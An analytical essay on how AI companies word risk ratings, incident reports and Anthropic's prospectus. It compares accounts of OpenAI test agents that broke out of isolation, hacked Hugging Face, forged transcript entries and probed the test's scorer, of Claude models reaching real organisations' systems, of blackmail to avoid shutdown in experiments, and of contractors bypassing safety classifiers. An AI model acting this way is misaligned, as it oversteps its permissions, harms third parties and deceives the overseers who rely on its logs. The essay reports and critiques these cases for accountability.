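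The cause was a setting meant for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging. The system had never recorded the missing conversations as suspicious, so Anthropic could not find them in the logs and had to go back to the raw transcripts. Its staff had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers, accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with both harmful and harmless possible uses.

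This is reassuring, but less so for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's questions would have looked like everyone else's. Staff read 30 of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, out of 378 by The Next Web's figures. Even if those 30 contained nothing bad, roughly 30 of the 378 could still have been bad without that result being surprising.

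In April, an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models they weren't assigned to, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took the model or any customer data.

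Anthropic thought the classifier gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February risk rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low", probably because, as The Next Web reports, the discovery made the company think it more likely that it had other undetected failures of the same kind.

### What the February rating was worth

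When Anthropic published that verdict, the gap had been open for about nine months. The company had cited its real-time filters as a protection, and in August it admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The rating accurately summarized an argument with a false premise. The error concerned where the filters ran, so neither testing the model nor reading the report more closely would have exposed it.

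A rating like this shows how the evidence looked to the people who wrote it, but not how likely they were to be wrong about their own safeguards. For a danger rated "very low", the chance that they were wrong can easily be larger than the rated risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards leave a risk of one in a million if they work as described, and that there is a 5% chance of an undiscovered gap that raises the risk to one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in 20,000, nearly all of it from the possible gap. On this reasoning, Anthropic's change of wording in August makes sense, as does its decision to apply the new word to February as well.

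Anthropic gave four ratings in February and within six months had retroactively raised one of them. METR had found the evidence for another, on automated research, inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion. Four ratings are far too few to establish an error rate, but this record is a reason not to read "very low" as an upper limit on the risk.

A company can also keep the same risk rating by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. By August it covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that would have come close to admitting that they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold reasonable for the main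 scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He now takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless technically crosses it, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it hasn't.

### Credit for disclosure, and the limits of the reviewer

The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, provided that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. The Next Web points out that it is unusual for a safety report to correct the previous one, and that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps.

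The favourable reading has considerable support. Few outsiders could have discovered a setting that switched off classifiers on a contractor platform, and Anthropic published the correction in its own report, with figures. Anthropic may also have had other motives, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to disclose known problems before investors bought. But a company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have mentioned the gap briefly and left February's rating unchanged.

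There is more reason to doubt that METR can be relied on to catch what Anthropic doesn't volunteer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it can't. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also traces part of METR's recent funding, through another organisation, to a foundation whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, but concedes he can't prove the money was meant for METR. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

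These ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books. But in its May review, METR told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and failed to support its conclusion, and in November it disagreed about the threshold. A captured reviewer would have had little reason to publish either criticism. It is harder to tell why METR has accepted the overall rating in every review, though the reason may be innocent, since current models may really pose little catastrophic risk. A model that METR thought dangerous and Anthropic did not would test METR's independence, but there hasn't been one yet.

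Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also demand an external review of any risk report. It did not do so for the August report.

None of these reviews shows what "low" would mean in another company's report. METR's findings concern whether Anthropic's evidence supports its wording, and a rival with weaker safeguards could use the same word for a larger risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, which assessed the danger of AI agents operating inside the companies outside their developers' control. The assessment ran from mid-February to mid-March, when Anthropic's contractor filters were still off, but it would not have found that gap because it dealt with a different danger.

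A company that has announced no such gap in its filters may not have one, or it may never have searched its contractors' transcripts. Ranking companies by the failures they have admitted would therefore put the ones that looked hardest at the bottom.

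## Company incident reports compared with independent investigations

A company is the only author of its risk ratings, but several people may describe the same incident, and readers can set the company's account beside a victim's or an investigator's. The fullest case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using a computer.)

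OpenAI was using its ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could hack. The test asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI designed it to keep agents isolated, but many reached the internet, traded tips on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

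Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone there knew whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. It published two fuller accounts on August 26, a 38-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

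### Who did what

| Account | Subject and verbs for the attack | Subject and verb for OpenAI's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | "The actor" escalated, harvested, moved | OpenAI's role not yet known |
| OpenAI, July 21 | "The models" identified and chained vulnerabilities | "Safeguards were intentionally not enabled" |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 26 | About 700 agents "attacked Hugging Face" | Safeguards and response outside the agreed scope |
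| OpenAI's post, August 26 | "OpenAI models" circumvented and compromised | "Weaknesses in how we responded" contributed |
| OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | "OpenAI models" circumvented and "performed computer network exploitation" | "Early signals" "could have triggered an earlier response" |

"Performed computer network exploitation" is a roundabout way to write "hacked", but in all three accounts OpenAI made its models the subject of active verbs, which makes clear who broke in. The exception is the July headline, which announced that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It omits that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement.

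OpenAI's wording gets vaguer when it describes its own staff. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The matching sentence in the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have". The first version admits a failure, while the second means only that an earlier response was possible. The verb may matter because outside lawyers helped OpenAI respond to the incident and California has since sued the company over it, but there is no evidence that a lawyer chose it.

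The technical report also gives the facts that make "should" the better word. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff responding to an alarm traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later. Only OpenAI has described these decisions, and the outsiders who checked its account of the agents have not checked its account of what its staff did.

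OpenAI's July statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" was true but left out a good deal. The alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and was about activity inside OpenAI's own network. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

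### What each account counted and how it explained the attack

| Account | Counts | Motive | Found only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Over 17,000 recorded events | None offered | The report to law enforcement |
| OpenAI, July 21, with later updates | No number of agents | Finding "a solution for ExploitGym" | Agents used four accounts on four other services |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 attackers, over 70,000 messages and files | Mainly learning how the test's scorer worked | Forged entries in about 7% of transcripts; no agent tried to alert a human |
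| OpenAI's post | 198 of 898 test tasks that no model had solved | Looking up solutions was "a primary driver" | Some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data |
| OpenAI's technical report | 41 Hugging Face servers, 14 credentials, four private code repositories | "Finding or stealing the solution" | The advice of June 27 |

These counts don't conflict, because they measure different things. Hugging Face's later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes about 17,600 actions by "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular. From inside Hugging Face, several hundred agents probably looked like one intruder. OpenAI doesn't have that excuse, because the investigators worked out the number of agents from OpenAI's data. It gave exact figures for servers and credentials, but none of its three accounts includes the number of agents.

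The accounts disagree about motive. On July 21, one day after it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The tools classified about 60 as mainly wanting to understand or reach the program that scored the test, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The team had no time to check these labels carefully, and most agents showed some interest in both.

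Studying the scorer in order to fool it is more serious than stealing an answer, which is ordinary cheating, because it attacks the means of catching cheats. OpenAI's August post contains evidence for the more serious interpretation. Agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right code because they thought the scorer would also check how they got it, which it didn't. But the sentence about the "primary driver" mentions only looking up solutions.

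A second disagreement is over the transcripts, the records of what each agent did. Wijk and colleagues found forged results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both accounts could be true if graders and monitors use other logs, or if OpenAI meant that its logs faithfully recorded a result the agent had already faked. But the investigators guessed that a grader would have read transcripts like theirs. The forgeries they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries. OpenAI had the investigators' draft a week before publication, so it had time to explain the difference.

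Early reports deserve some patience because companies often don't know the facts yet, and legal reporting deadlines can force them to publish anyway. Hugging Face handled this well on July 16 by stating what it didn't know, including which model was behind the attack and whether customer data was affected. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary, but it made its claim about motive, which held up worst, without a real hedge. It also had to clarify its July 21 reference to a "pre-release model", saying a week later that the model was a prototype "never intended for public release".

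### What the investigators could see

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, on whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. They concluded that it did, partly because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The question was fair, and the answer moves some of the blame from the models to the test.

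The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them nearly all of it. They discovered the forged results only on the third visit, so if OpenAI had stopped after the second, the public would probably not know about them. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but their access depended on OpenAI's willingness to give it.

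The outside investigators edited their report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. They also disclose that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. The editing may have narrowed the gap between their language and OpenAI's.

A more unusual source of softening was the AI model that read the transcripts. The three-person team had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. Its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second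 AI reviewer to check the case, and that reviewer suggested the first summary might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change. As companies use models for more of this reading, some euphemisms in incident reports may come from the models' summaries.

### Anthropic's three incidents, later four

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of the three break-ins by Claude models, says plainly in its central sentence that a Claude model reached the internet and "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations". The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found such access in six, four of which involved the same organisation, according to the figures Willison (2026) quotes.

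Fortune (2026) reported more bluntly that the models had "hacked into" the three organisations. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* used a softer phrase than Anthropic did, "unintended access". "Unauthorized" is the better word because it concerns whether the organisations that owned the systems had given permission, whereas "unintended" concerns only what Anthropic intended. Both articles rest on Anthropic's post, so neither is independent evidence.

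Anthropic's account is softer about the cause. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments run by third parties. "Misconfiguration" describes a mistake without identifying who made it. Anthropic itself told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false. A model that attacks what it has been told is a dummy target has not obviously disobeyed anyone, so the important question is what it did after learning otherwise. Here one phrase covers all three models, but Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that they behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

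Anthropic promised to update its post if details changed, and they did when it found a January case in August. That case raised the count to four and moved the earliest known incident back from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) keeps the phrase "unauthorized access" and again attributes the access to the misconfiguration. It also describes a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took "a series of unauthorized actions on the live ...". A misconfiguration can't explain that case, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic then refers to analysing "both incidents", which counts the break-ins at three organisations as one.

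Two companies' hacking tests in one year are a small sample. They are also not a random one, because Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's embarrassment then led Anthropic to check its own records. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. For most of these incidents, no second party has written a report.

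### Choosing words for an incident

Plainer words are not always more accurate, because some add a claim about intent. "Hacking" means breaking into a system on purpose, whatever the reason. The transcripts support using that word, but they don't show a wish to harm Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues call the message board "unsanctioned", which fits because OpenAI had not approved it. "Forbidden" would suggest that someone had told the agents not to use one. For the attack, "unsanctioned" is too weak. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and the investigators found that agents often recognised they were out of bounds. "Unauthorised break-in" is accurate and requires no assumptions beyond what the agents wrote.

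**"Unexpected behaviour"** describes the observer's surprise, some of which was real. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, said the attack had surprised her. But OpenAI used the phrase in its technical report for what it detected on July 19, after its staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. By then this kind of behaviour was no longer unexpected, though its scale was. "Cheating", which OpenAI uses elsewhere in the report, would have been more informative.

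OpenAI calls the whole incident a **"warning shot"**, in quotation marks. A warning shot misses on purpose, but this attack forced a company to rebuild its systems, so "breach" is the right word. The phrase isn't simply corporate softening, since Cotra also called the attack a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. She used the phrase to stress the danger ahead, which it does well, but it makes the damage already done sound like only a warning.

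"Overly agentic" is developers' jargon for a model that does more than its user wanted. OpenAI's accounts of the breach don't use the term, but "hyperfocused" similarly presents misconduct as too much of a good quality. The investigators' report calls the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model", a name that came from OpenAI, though OpenAI's own post calls it "Internal Model 1". It is plainer to describe the act, as in "The agent used login details it had no permission to use", which makes no guess about the agent's character.

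Some blunt words overstate what happened. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, includes "rogue", which suggests a machine with plans of its own. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI". The transcripts mostly show agents trying to pass a test, though many also gave up their own chances in order to help the others. "Escaped" fits OpenAI's agents, which broke through a barrier, better than it fits Claude in the July cases, where a mistake had left internet access open.

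## Financial risk disclosures and Anthropic's prospectus

US law has long required companies that sell shares to the public to describe their risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue over a misleading description. Investors can therefore sometimes win a lawsuit over a soft phrase, which most readers of a system card or an incident report could not do. The requirement has also given researchers tens of thousands of risk disclosures to study, along with a record of what happened to the companies afterwards. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it had to describe some of the dangers covered in its risk reports to readers with a right to sue.

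### What US law asks for

A company going public must publish a prospectus as part of a registration statement (Form S-1) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The prospectus must include a risk factor section covering the "material" factors that make the shares a risky or speculative purchase. Since December 2005, most listed companies have also had to include this section in their annual reports and report material changes to their risk factors every quarter.

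A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would wipe it out. The expected loss is $500 million, so a danger rated "very low" in a risk report can still belong in a prospectus.

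The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a reason to write good warnings by protecting them from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company qualifies for this safe harbour if it identifies a statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful" cautionary language about the important factors that could make it wrong. Courts have refused to count boilerplate or warnings about problems that had already occurred. But several have protected forecasts with meaningful warnings regardless of what executives privately believed, because Congress made not knowing that a forecast was false a separate defence.

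Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from the safe harbour, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if a prospectus contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, whereas investors who sue over a later annual report usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy.

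The law also covers hedges such as "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer could be liable. Anthropic wrote "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals" about a model in a risk report, months before it sold shares to the public, but readers should still ask what the staff had done to find out.

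### What studies of risk wording found

*When Is a Liability Not a Liability* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) examined 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Earlier researchers had often measured the tone of company reports with a list of negative words compiled for psychology and sociology. In this sample, 73.8% of the words flagged by that list were not usually negative in a financial document, including "tax", "liability" and the "vice" in "vice-president". Loughran and McDonald wrote their own lists, including one of words for uncertainty and one of weak modal words, such as "might" and "possible". Companies that used more of these words had more volatile share prices over the following year, according to *Annual report readability, tone ambiguity, and the cost of borrowing*.

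Loughran and McDonald also adjusted for words that nearly every company uses. In one version of their count, a word's weight depends on the logarithm of the total number of reports divided by the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so this reduces its weight by more than 90%. A word that appeared in every report would have zero weight. Anyone counting hedges in system cards could use the same correction, since "may" probably appears in all of them.

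Loughran and McDonald (2013), in *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language*, found that companies with more uncertain language in their prospectuses had larger first-day price rises, larger changes to the offer price beforehand and more volatility afterwards. A large first-day rise means the company could have sold its shares for more, so vague wording may cost it money. But a company with an uncertain future has to write an uncertain prospectus, and a correlation can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the business.

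Risk factors are often vague, but they do carry information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, studied the sections that companies had to add to their annual reports from 2005. Riskier companies listed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. On average, then, a long section reflects the company's risk as well as its lawyers' caution.

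*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific risk factors were by using a program to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the number of words. Investors reacted more strongly to reports with specific risk factors, and financial analysts were better at judging those companies' risk. The measure is crude, since a pointless date scores as highly as an important one, but anyone can apply it to a sentence in a system card, such as "Catastrophic misuse is unlikely", which scores zero.

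In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Most companies copy last year's text and make small edits, so a large edit suggests something has happened. An investor who bought the companies that changed their wording least and bet against those that changed it most would have beaten the market by up to 1.88 percentage points a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

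One of their examples is Baxter, a medical device maker. In its February 2010 report, Baxter expanded its account of its trouble with the US drug regulator over its infusion pumps. The share price hardly reacted, then fell that spring as the regulator ordered a recall. The information was public, but investors had apparently not compared the report with the previous one.

Other researchers have found investors more alert. According to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, companies that updated their risk factors had significantly lower share returns around the filing date. Companies have to update risk factors in a quarterly report only when something material has changed, so these updates are easier to notice than edits in a long annual report. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* links larger changes in individual risk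 factors to less uncertainty about the company's risk, as measured by option prices. Investors seem to find specific bad news less worrying than what they had imagined.

These results support Zhu's method of comparing successive versions of a safety framework. They don't prove that a reworded framework predicts an accident, because the finance researchers could test against thousands of share-price outcomes, and AI safety has no equivalent.

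### Warning about something that has already happened

In March 2018, Google found that a software flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed the private profile data of hundreds of thousands of users over about three years. According to investors who later sued, its lawyers warned senior executives that disclosing the flaw would draw scrutiny from regulators, and the executives did not disclose it. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned in its most recent annual report that concerns about privacy could hurt its business. In two quarterly reports after the discovery, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

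*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story that October, and the shares fell. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the investors' case proceed. It held that a warning can mislead if it treats a risk as purely hypothetical when the risk has already occurred. The court did not decide whether Alphabet had committed fraud, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in 2023 in a case against Facebook, now Meta. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation. By then it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that this had not yet harmed its business when it filed the report. The court ruled that investors could still claim the warning was misleading, because the improper access had already occurred.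 The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, which left the ruling in place.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took a narrower view in 2015. It reasoned that risk factors are about the future and that readers don't take them as a report on the present.

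The SEC has used the same theory against Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 over risk disclosures worded as hypothetical. In October 2024 it also settled with four companies hit by the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software.

| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC found it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Breaches were a hypothetical risk | Intruders had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
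| Avaya | The intruder had reached a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Generic warnings about intrusions | It had discovered an intrusion | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | An account of the attack that omitted key details | The kind of code stolen, and how many encrypted credentials the intruder had reached | $990,000 |

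Avaya's phrase is closest to the wording in AI companies' reports. It was literally true but understated the breach by describing only the smaller part. None of the four companies admitted or denied the findings, so the settlements show what the SEC objected to but set no precedent. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing companies with hindsight.

In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. He rejected the claim about risk factors because the company had warned investors of the danger in stark terms. He let the SEC continue with a claim about a security statement on the company's website, which allegedly described much better practices than its engineers followed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, but the ruling shows that a safety claim outside official filings can still lead to a securities lawsuit,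 which matters for companies that put their system cards online.

Investors usually sue after a share price falls, so a company is unlikely to be sued over soft wording if the problem it obscures never becomes public. Journalists exposed the problems at both Google and Facebook. Financial risk disclosures have no equivalent of the routine inspectors in the theory section's worked example.

### Anthropic's 69,800 words

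Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, published the filing on October 26 and amended it three times by November 17. The risk factors section in the October version ran to 69,800 words, which would take about four hours and 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. It is more than twice as long as the average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection. Among the technology companies compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the quantum computing company Quantinuum had the next longest section, at 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600.

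Most news coverage led with the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full 61-word sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes the concerns to people inside Anthropic and to outside researchers, regulators and others. The stated concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could" pose these risks if developers don't build and run them with appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy.

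The wording protects Anthropic in several ways. Anthropic refers to AI systems in general, so it makes no claim about Claude. It describes the danger as depending on somebody failing to take precautions. It reports that people have concerns without stating whether it shares them. The sentence scores zero on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure because it contains no name, date or figure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The passive sentence does refer to people "within our organization", but a reader would not guess from it how worried some of them are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's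 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

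Reporters called the filing extreme and Mowshowitz called it mild. Both descriptions are fair, because the reporters compared it with other companies' prospectuses and he compared it with what Anthropic's own people have said. Before the filing, The State of AI, an online publication, had argued that Anthropic's candour had carried no penalty until then but was "about to acquire a price", since a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to invest.

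Anthropic was plainer about some things that had already happened. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Lawyers write "have been and may" to avoid the mistake that Alphabet and Facebook allegedly made. But a company can satisfy the courts' concern about tense and still reveal little. The clause about safeguards omits who got past them, when and how often.

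In its passage on measuring alignment, Anthropic described one problem as having already happened and another as only possible. It wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviours, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. Using "may" would be legally risky under the Ninth Circuit's rulings if the company's staff already had evidence of a decline. METR suspected in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment results. In an earlier draft of the filing, which Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic wrote more firmly that models' potential awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. Anthropic may have meant that its measurements already had limits and could get worse, which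 would make both statements accurate.

Anthropic also warned that, with AI contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to the Associated Press. As with most of the warnings, it then explained that this could hurt its business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that harms to the public appear only as possible costs to the company. His register of 103 AI risks includes deskilling, the loss of human ability through reliance on machines, which he did not find in the filing. The omission follows from the law, which requires companies to disclose what makes their shares risky. He suggests a separate statement of risks to the public.

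### The same facts for other readers

Anthropic's statements to investors are worth comparing with its statements to everyone else, because investors are not the people most likely to be harmed by a model's mistakes.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it told other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Claude can give them | A help page explains why and advises checking anything important |
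| Users under 18 | Its age checks have let minors through | A help page describes "safety systems in place" to detect them |
| Break-ins during tests | Four models got into outsiders' systems; one became an administrator and read personal information | Research and incident posts give a fuller account |
| Blackmail | Models, including its own, have shown behaviour "resembling blackmail" | A 2025 research post describes the experiments |
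| Recognising tests | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | The August risk report lists the problem as a limitation |

The blackmail row shows how the audience can change the emphasis. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, models ran email accounts at invented companies, and many threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Willison, a member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The researchers, who wanted a vivid result, wrote "blackmail", but Anthropic wrote "resembling blackmail" when selling shares. The softer phrase is defensible because the victims were fictional, but investors who learn of the behaviour without the set-up can't tell whether it happened in a test or to a customer.

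Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter about technical documentation, turned this kind of comparison into a score. In *This Week In AI Docs*, Ball (2026) picked six risk factors from the November 17 amendment that would affect a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, then looked for each fact on the pages those people would reach. A disclosure earned two points if the user's page carried the same specific fact, one if users got a weaker version or the fact appeared only in a research post, and none if she found it only in the prospectus.

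Anthropic scored six out of twelve. The warning about wrong answers earned full marks, four disclosures earned one point each, and one earned nothing. The case of minors is the most troubling, because a parent reading the help page would learn about a detection system and an identity check but not that children had got past them. The page on age checks dates from May 2026 and the one on wrong answers from March, so neither could have mentioned the September 9 research post about the four break-ins.

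Ball alone scored the test, chose its six items and invented its scale. She gave research posts one point however detailed they were, which lowered Anthropic's score by a point on each of two items. Without that rule, Anthropic would have scored eight out of twelve. Ball calls the pattern "Audience Inversion", meaning that disclosure becomes more specific the further the reader is from the person who bears the risk. Her results only partly fit that description, because some research posts contained more detail than the prospectus. The detail is missing from the help pages, which a reader can confirm in a few minutes without accepting her scale.

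### What liability changed

Liability alone can't explain the length of Anthropic's 93-page risk factors section. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public under the same law with about 38 pages of risk factors. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also sells rockets and internet service. But Anthropic was already publishing risk reports of more than 100 pages when no investor could sue over them.

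The law pushes every company to write more, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one takes only a paragraph and can protect the company in court even if few people read it. This makes the disclosures hard to use. Mowshowitz, who reads such documents closely, found most of the filing to be repetitive boilerplate.

Liability probably had more influence on the prospectus's verb tenses. Anthropic told investors that its models have shown dangerous abilities, that people have got past its safeguards, and that minors have got past its age checks. A less careful company would have written that these things "could" happen. Most of these admissions were already public in a research post or a risk report. The admission about minors seems to have gone further than anything Anthropic told parents, and Ball found at least one of her six facts only in the prospectus. So the threat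 of lawsuits produced a lot of text and a few firmer admissions.

Anthropic's prospectus did not give probabilities for the dangers it described. None of the reporters who highlighted its most alarming passages quoted one, and the law doesn't require any. A company must disclose a danger if its likelihood and size together make it material, but it can do so by saying the danger "could" occur, without giving its estimate of the likelihood. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", and in October it warned investors of existential risk. The two statements are consistent because the August rating covered particular models, while the October warning covered AI in general and gave no likelihood.

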